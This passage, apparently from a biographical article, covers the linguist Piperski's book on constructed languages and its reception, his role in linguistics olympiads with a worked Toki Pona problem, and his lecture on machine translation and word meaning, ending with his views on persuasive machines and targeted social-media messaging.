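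In 2020 he said that technology was achieving this equality in another way. Children in any country can now watch cartoons in English, whereas a nineteenth-century Russian peasant had no access to French. He argued that even without a universal translator, people have such easy access to a common language that they no longer need a specially designed one.

Cartoons make English easier to learn, but native speakers still don't have to learn it as a foreign language. Piperski also notes in the book that people find related languages easier, as Russians do with Serbian and Finns with Estonian, so English cartoons should help a Dutch child more than a Korean one. His claim that technology brings equality is therefore too strong. His claim that it removes the need for a universal language is more convincing, because someone who can already talk to hundreds of millions of people in English has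 little practical reason to learn a fairer language with far fewer speakers.

A constructed language would not be equally easy for everyone to learn either. Most Esperanto roots come from Romance and Germanic languages, so a Spaniard can learn them more easily than a Korean can. The German interlinguist Detlev Blanke, whose work Košecký also reviews, considered drawing the vocabulary from languages around the world in proportion to their number of speakers, but concluded that the mixture would be too varied to be useful. Solresol comes closer to treating all learners equally, but only because its words are unfamiliar to everyone.

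Some linguists would reduce the inequality by changing who decides what correct English is. Sabine Fiedler treats the missing *-s* in *she go* as a feature of English as an international language, not a mistake, and Henry Widdowson argued that native speakers have no right to judge this variety. Košecký replies that in practice native speakers still judge it, and that it has no settled norm of its own yet.

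Piperski doesn't expect the world to end up with a single language. He cited an estimate that one language dies every two weeks, or about 2,500 in a century, and guessed that today's 7,000 would shrink to a few hundred. If that rate stayed constant, the decline would take more than 250 years.

### Prizes and reviews

The book won the 2017 Enlightener Prize, a Russian award for popular science, in the humanities category. HSE reported at the time that the organisers announced the winners on 16 November. Its article of February 2018 wrongly puts the award in December; another website republished Dmitry Ivanov's report *"Enlightener"-2017* (2017), written during the ceremony, on 20 November. The winner in each category received 700,000 roubles, and the publisher received another 130,000 to promote the book. The physicist Alexey Semikhatov chaired the jury, which included the prominent linguist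 Vladimir Plungyan.

In late January 2018 the Russian Academy of Sciences announced a second award for the book, in its competition for young researchers in literature and languages. This suggests that scholars also took the book seriously.

Košecký's review is the most detailed. He calls the book instructive and inspiring, and particularly likes its short account of Latino sine flexione, a Latin without endings that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano published in 1903. He is not a detached reviewer, since he belongs to a Berlin society that mainly studies planned languages such as Esperanto, and a photograph with the English version of his review shows him with Piperski and the book.

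Košecký's main objection is to the classification. He writes that specialists distinguish projects that were never used, semi-planned languages with some real use, such as Volapük and Interlingua, and fully functioning planned languages, a group that includes only Esperanto. This distinction would have been useful in the chapter on international languages, whose success depends on finding users, but it suits the rest of the book less well because Peterson and Tolkien never set out to create a community of speakers. Košecký also dislikes the Russian term "artificial languages", preferring "planned", and he thinks Piperski defines interlinguistics too narrowly by leaving out how national languages are used internationally.

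He found one factual error. Piperski writes that most Norwegians speak Bokmål, the more common of the country's two standard languages. Bokmål is mainly a written standard, and most Norwegians who write it speak a local dialect.

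## Linguistics olympiads and popular lectures

A linguistics olympiad is a contest in which school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a small set of examples. Piperski competed in two international olympiads as a teenager and has helped prepare problems for later contests since his student days. He has also given popular lectures for adults, including one in January 2020 about what computers can and cannot do with language.

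### How the contests work

The olympiad began at Moscow State University in 1965 and stopped after 1982. The institute that is now RSUH revived it in 1988. The two universities have run it together since 1989, with help from HSE since 2014, according to Arkadiev, Bulakh and colleagues (2026), in *LVI Традиционная олимпиада по лингвистике*, the problem booklet for the second round of the 56th Moscow contest. Piperski studied at one of these universities and taught at the other two.

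The problems follow a model that the linguist Andrey Zaliznyak set out in 1963. Each problem contains all the data students need and uses a language they are unlikely to know, so they must rely on reasoning rather than prior knowledge. Authors now search widely for such languages. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2026) include one about family terms in Sakurabiat, which about 13 people speak in the Brazilian Amazon.

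At the international contest, each student has six hours to solve five problems. Teams then work on a single harder problem, normally for four hours. Dictionaries and phones are forbidden. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *IOL rules and guidelines for contestants* also require students to explain their answers, unless a problem's instructions differ, and even a perfect answer scores less without an explanation. Students must summarise the facts they discovered about the language, not how they discovered them. A student who gives two answers where the jury wants one gets no marks for either, even if one is right.

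The Moscow jury also looks mainly at a student's conclusions about how the language works. But one problem does reward knowledge of a foreign language. Students write a sentence of at most 13 words in the foreign language they know best and give synonyms for at least four of the words.

### A problem in Toki Pona

One of the shortest problems in the 2026 Moscow booklet is by L. Otsuka, for students in the eighth and ninth grades. It is about Toki Pona, a language with very few words that appears in Piperski's book. More than 3,000 people now know it to some degree. Students get nine phrases, listed here alphabetically, and their nine translations in jumbled order:

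- *ilo kalama, ilo tawa, jan ike, jan ilo, kasi telo, poki kasi, poki telo, telo kasi, telo tawa*
- seaweed, enemy, tea, musical instrument, bottle of water, river, flower pot, car, robot

They have to match the two lists, translate *poki* and *jan*, and find the Toki Pona for "traveller", "swim" and "sound". One solution goes like this.

1. *Telo* and *kasi* are the only words that occur together in both orders. Among the translations, tea and seaweed both combine water with a plant, so one of the two words means "water" and the other "plant".
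2. *Telo* occurs in four phrases and *kasi* in three. Four translations involve water (seaweed, tea, bottle of water, river) and three involve plants (seaweed, tea, flower pot). *Telo* is therefore "water" and *kasi* "plant".
3. The only other phrase with *kasi* is *poki kasi*, which must be the flower pot. That makes *poki* a container and *poki telo* the bottle of water. *Telo tawa* is then the river, and *tawa* has to do with movement.
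4. A *poki telo* is a kind of container, not a kind of water, so the main word comes first and its description follows. *Telo kasi*, "plant water", is tea, and *kasi telo*, "water plant", is seaweed.
5. *Ilo tawa* is something that moves, the car, so *ilo* is a tool or machine. Of the three phrases left, only *jan ike* lacks *ilo*, and of the three translations left, only "enemy" is not a machine. *Jan* is then "person", *jan ilo* "robot" and *ilo kalama* "musical instrument".

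The new words follow from the same rule. A traveller is *jan tawa*, a "moving person", and a sound is *kalama*. "Swim" is *tawa telo*, "water movement", which is the phrase for "river" with its words reversed.

Russian students get a little help here because *vodorosl'* "seaweed" literally means "water growth", whereas a German who read *Alge* would get no such help. This does no harm in Moscow, where everyone reads the problems in Russian, but an international contest has to be equally difficult in every language.

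### Piperski's problems and posts

This is one reason the international olympiad has a permanent committee, which spends the year before each contest writing, testing and reviewing the problems in all the working languages. The International Linguistics Olympiad's *Problem Committee* page lists Piperski as tech coordinator. According to the page, he competed in 2004 and 2005, when he was 14 and 15, and has been on the committee since 2006. Narva-Jõesuu Summer Schools, where he teaches corpus linguistics and Germanic languages, dates his work on both the committee and the jury from 2007. Piperski says he began teaching school students and organising contests for them in 2008.

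He wrote a problem for each of the next three international contests, and their difficulty varied widely. Contestants averaged 5.8 points out of 20 on *Old Norse* (2008), which was about poetry, 1.3 on *Old Indic* (2009), and 14.3 on *Blissymbolics* (2010).

His Old Indic problem was about stress, which later became one of his research subjects. According to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2009), contestants first had to explain why the stress of four word stems, including *pat-i-* "lord", could not be determined from the data. They then had to mark the stress of twelve others, such as *phe-na-* "foam" and *svap-na-* "sleep". Andrey Nikulin of the Moscow team, one of the three contestants with the best solutions, now sits on the committee with him.

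For the 2010 problem, Piperski, then 20, used the picture signs of Charles Bliss. Contestants matched eleven words, among them "western", "merry", "saliva" and "to weep", with their symbols, and then wrote the symbols for five more, including "east" and "sad". Without knowing the signs, they could look for parts that the symbols of related words had in common. Piperski was also editor-in-chief of that year's whole set, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Individual Contest Problems* (2010).

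He was one of the editors of the 2026 problems and a member of the Bucharest jury that supervised the exams, marked the papers and gave the awards. According to the Asia Pacific Linguistics Olympiad's *International Board* page, he has been on that olympiad's board since 2024 and also belongs to the problem committee of the Moscow contest.

The jury list for Bucharest, on the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Local Organizing Committee* page, describes him as a senior lecturer at Stockholm and a research fellow at Erlangen. The contest took place in July and August 2026, after the funding for the Erlangen project had ended, so he may have kept both posts. But the biography may be out of date, since it appears word for word on the committee's page.

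### Writing and lecturing for the public

Piperski's talks for a general audience are on PostNauka and YouTube. He also co-wrote a 2017 dictionary of Russian internet language, which Maxim Krongauz edited. In 2019 he published *Андрей Анатольевич Зализняк (1935–2017)*, a 15-page memorial article on Zaliznyak, in the journal *Математическое просвещение* ("Mathematical Enlightenment"). Zaliznyak had inspired the olympiads and described the dialect of medieval Novgorod from letters on birch bark.

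In his 2020 conversation with Alexander Mazalov, Piperski said that popularizers of science use manipulative techniques all the time. A schoolchild has to sit through a lesson, but an adult at a public lecture can leave halfway and find other entertainment. Some speakers attract people with simplicity, and others let listeners feel that they now belong to "higher spheres". Piperski did not think his knowledge placed him above his audience. He said he could talk about linguistics, while somebody else could make a good soup, which he could not do at all.

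He also thought an amateur could do real work in linguistics. Anyone can listen to people in their own town and compile a dictionary of local words, and a beginner in computational linguistics needs only a home computer. But someone who wants to reconstruct a language from 8,000 years ago has to learn Greek, Sanskrit, Latin and Old Irish first.

### Onions, bows and suitcases

On 26 January 2020 Piperski gave a lecture for the Repnoe school called "Will the computer replace linguists and translators?" He began with a Russian paragraph explaining what a pandemic is and Google Translate's English version of it. The translation reads well, but its most obvious slip is "sometimes they talk about a pandemic of obesity", where *they* refers to nobody because the Russian sentence has no subject.

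He then turned to sentences that only look easy. *Мама купила лук и капусту* (*Mama kupila luk i kapustu*) means "Mum bought onions and cabbage". *Luk* is also the word for a bow, as in *Солдат принёс лук и колчан*, "The soldier brought a bow and quiver". *Kapusta* is also slang for money, *kupit'* ("buy") can also mean "bribe", "win over", "fool" or "draw" a card, and *mama* can also mean "mother-in-law". Together, the dictionary senses give 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations, but a Russian speaker notices only one.

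Piperski showed how a computer can find it. The method assumes that parts of meaning tend to recur across the words of a sentence. The program looks up every sense of every word and chooses the set of definitions with the most words in common. Michael Lesk published a well-known version of this method in 1986. In the dictionary on the slides, an onion is a "garden plant of the lily family" with edible leaves or bulbs, and cabbage is a "garden plant of the cruciferous family" with leaves that people eat. A bow is a hand weapon for shooting arrows, made from a springy rod and a string. If the program ignores prepositions and treats different forms of a word as the same, the definitions of *kupit'*, *luk* and *kapusta* overlap as follows.

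| *Luk* | *Kapusta* | Words in common | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| onion | cabbage | garden, plant, family, leaf | 4 |
| onion | money | money (also in "acquire for money") | 1 |
| bow | money | money (also in "acquire for money") | 1 |
| bow | cabbage | none | 0 |

The "onion" sense clearly scores higher. In the sentence about the soldier, the "bow" sense should score higher, because a definition of "quiver" can hardly avoid mentioning arrows. But the method depends on the chance wording of dictionary entries. The definitions of "bow" and "mother-in-law" both contain "usually", for instance, so the "bow" sense gains a point from an irrelevant match. And in "Mum bought *luk*", which doesn't mention cabbage, neither sense has a meaningful word in common with the rest of the sentence.

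Pronouns are harder still. After *Петя положил книгу на стол* ("Petya put the book on the table"), the next sentence can begin with *он*, which means "he" or, for a masculine noun, "it". *Он* can refer to Petya or the table, but not to the book, which is feminine in Russian. The rest of the sentence shows which is meant, Petya if *он* was very tired and decided to have some tea, or the table if *он* was made of mahogany. Journalists add to the difficulty by avoiding repetition. In three sentences of a football report on the slides, the club Spartak is also called "Dmitry Alenichev's charges", "the red-and-whites", "the hosts of the Otkritie Arena" and "the Spartakites".

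Winograd schemas isolate this difficulty. They are pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, which changes what the pronoun refers to:

- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.
- The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too *large*.

"It" refers to the suitcase in the sentence with *small* and to the trophy in the one with *large*. Counting the words that definitions share doesn't help here, because "small" and "large" apply equally well to both objects. The reader has to know that an object fits in a suitcase only if it is smaller than the suitcase. A translator into French has to know this too, because "trophy" is masculine in French and *valise* "suitcase" is feminine, so the two sentences need different pronouns.

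Large language models now routinely handle sentences like the onion and suitcase examples. They rely on what they have learned from enormous amounts of text about which words and situations go together, and don't look up definitions.

The lecture explained an early form of that idea. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical settings, can only work with numbers, so each word has to be turned into numbers. Piperski quoted the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." He then gave five sentences with the rare word *кашне* (*kashne*). In one, a man has a kashne wound round his neck on a stuffy night. In another, someone wears one with a leather coat and a cap, and in a third, a prisoner hangs a wet towel round his neck like a kashne. Someone who has never seen the word will guess that it means a scarf.

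A computer can make the same guess by recording which words occur near each other. Words with similar neighbours get similar numbers and can be pictured as points close together in space. The slides show *cat* as a list of 100 numbers, from −0.035 to −0.059. The individual numbers mean nothing to a human reader, but a program can use them to measure how far *cat* is from *dog* or *cabbage*. The Erlangen team later used the same principle to group whole lines of text about eyes.

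One list of numbers per word cannot distinguish the two meanings of *luk*, "onion" and "bow", because they have the same spelling and would get the same list. A translation program must also consider the rest of the sentence. Neural systems do this, and Google had used one for Russian since March 2017. The translations on Piperski's slides, apparently by a machine, get *luk* right both times but mistranslate the English joke "Fruit flies like a banana" as the Russian for "Fruit flies are like bananas".

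He drew a parallel with chess. In 1949 Claude Shannon considered a program that would examine every possibility. Looking three moves ahead means examining about a billion variations, which at a millionth of a second each would take some 17 minutes per move. In 2017 the neural program AlphaZero, after four hours of playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, the best traditional program. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

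Near the end, the slides present the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers convince people outside, but the person understands none of them, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The slides describe this as an experiment about the limits of artificial intelligence, but they do not evaluate it or directly answer the question in the title.

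Piperski was less reserved with Mazalov. He expected more and more computers to talk like people and to startle us when we realise they are machines. But he did not believe that language could exist without people, since people have goals and language is only their tool. By November 2024, when he and Nathan Dykes spoke about ChatGPT in Erlangen, he was concerned with whether researchers could trace how a machine had reached its answer.

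### A super-persuasive machine

Mazalov also raised the possibility that a machine could become more persuasive than any human being. He said that rhetoric is a set of rules that textbooks have collected over two thousand years, and that if a machine can learn chess and overtake people within a few years, someone could teach it these rules too. He asked whether the machine's owner would then gain an overwhelming advantage.

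Piperski thought that such a machine, if it appeared, was unlikely to stay in the hands of one group for long. He expected it to raise competition to a new level, but he did not think anyone would use it to enslave everyone else. He compared it to machine translation, which began as a military project. Each side believed that it would learn to translate and defeat the other, but in the end everybody got the technology.

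Piperski's answer addressed who would control such a machine, not whether anyone could build one. His comparison with translation is only partly reassuring. Free translation programs did spread around the world, and chatbots have spread even faster, so he was probably right that no one can keep this kind of technology secret for long. But a translation program is just as useful when everyone else has one, whereas persuasion can be a contest, and a group that was ahead for a few months could win an election in that time. Wide access also doesn't give users control over a machine, since anyone can use Google Translate but Google decides how it works.

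Mazalov then asked about social networks, which critics accused of tailoring messages to each user and turning people into Trump voters. Piperski agreed that such techniques could probably be made more effective but saw no great harm in them. He said that neutral information had never existed and that people had always chosen the sources they liked. Before Facebook, some watched Channel One on television while others watched NTV or the music channel Muz-TV. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks news used to be impartial, but it overlooks the fact that everyone who watched Channel One saw the same broadcast, so a rival could answer it the next day. A message written for one person may never reach anyone who would object.
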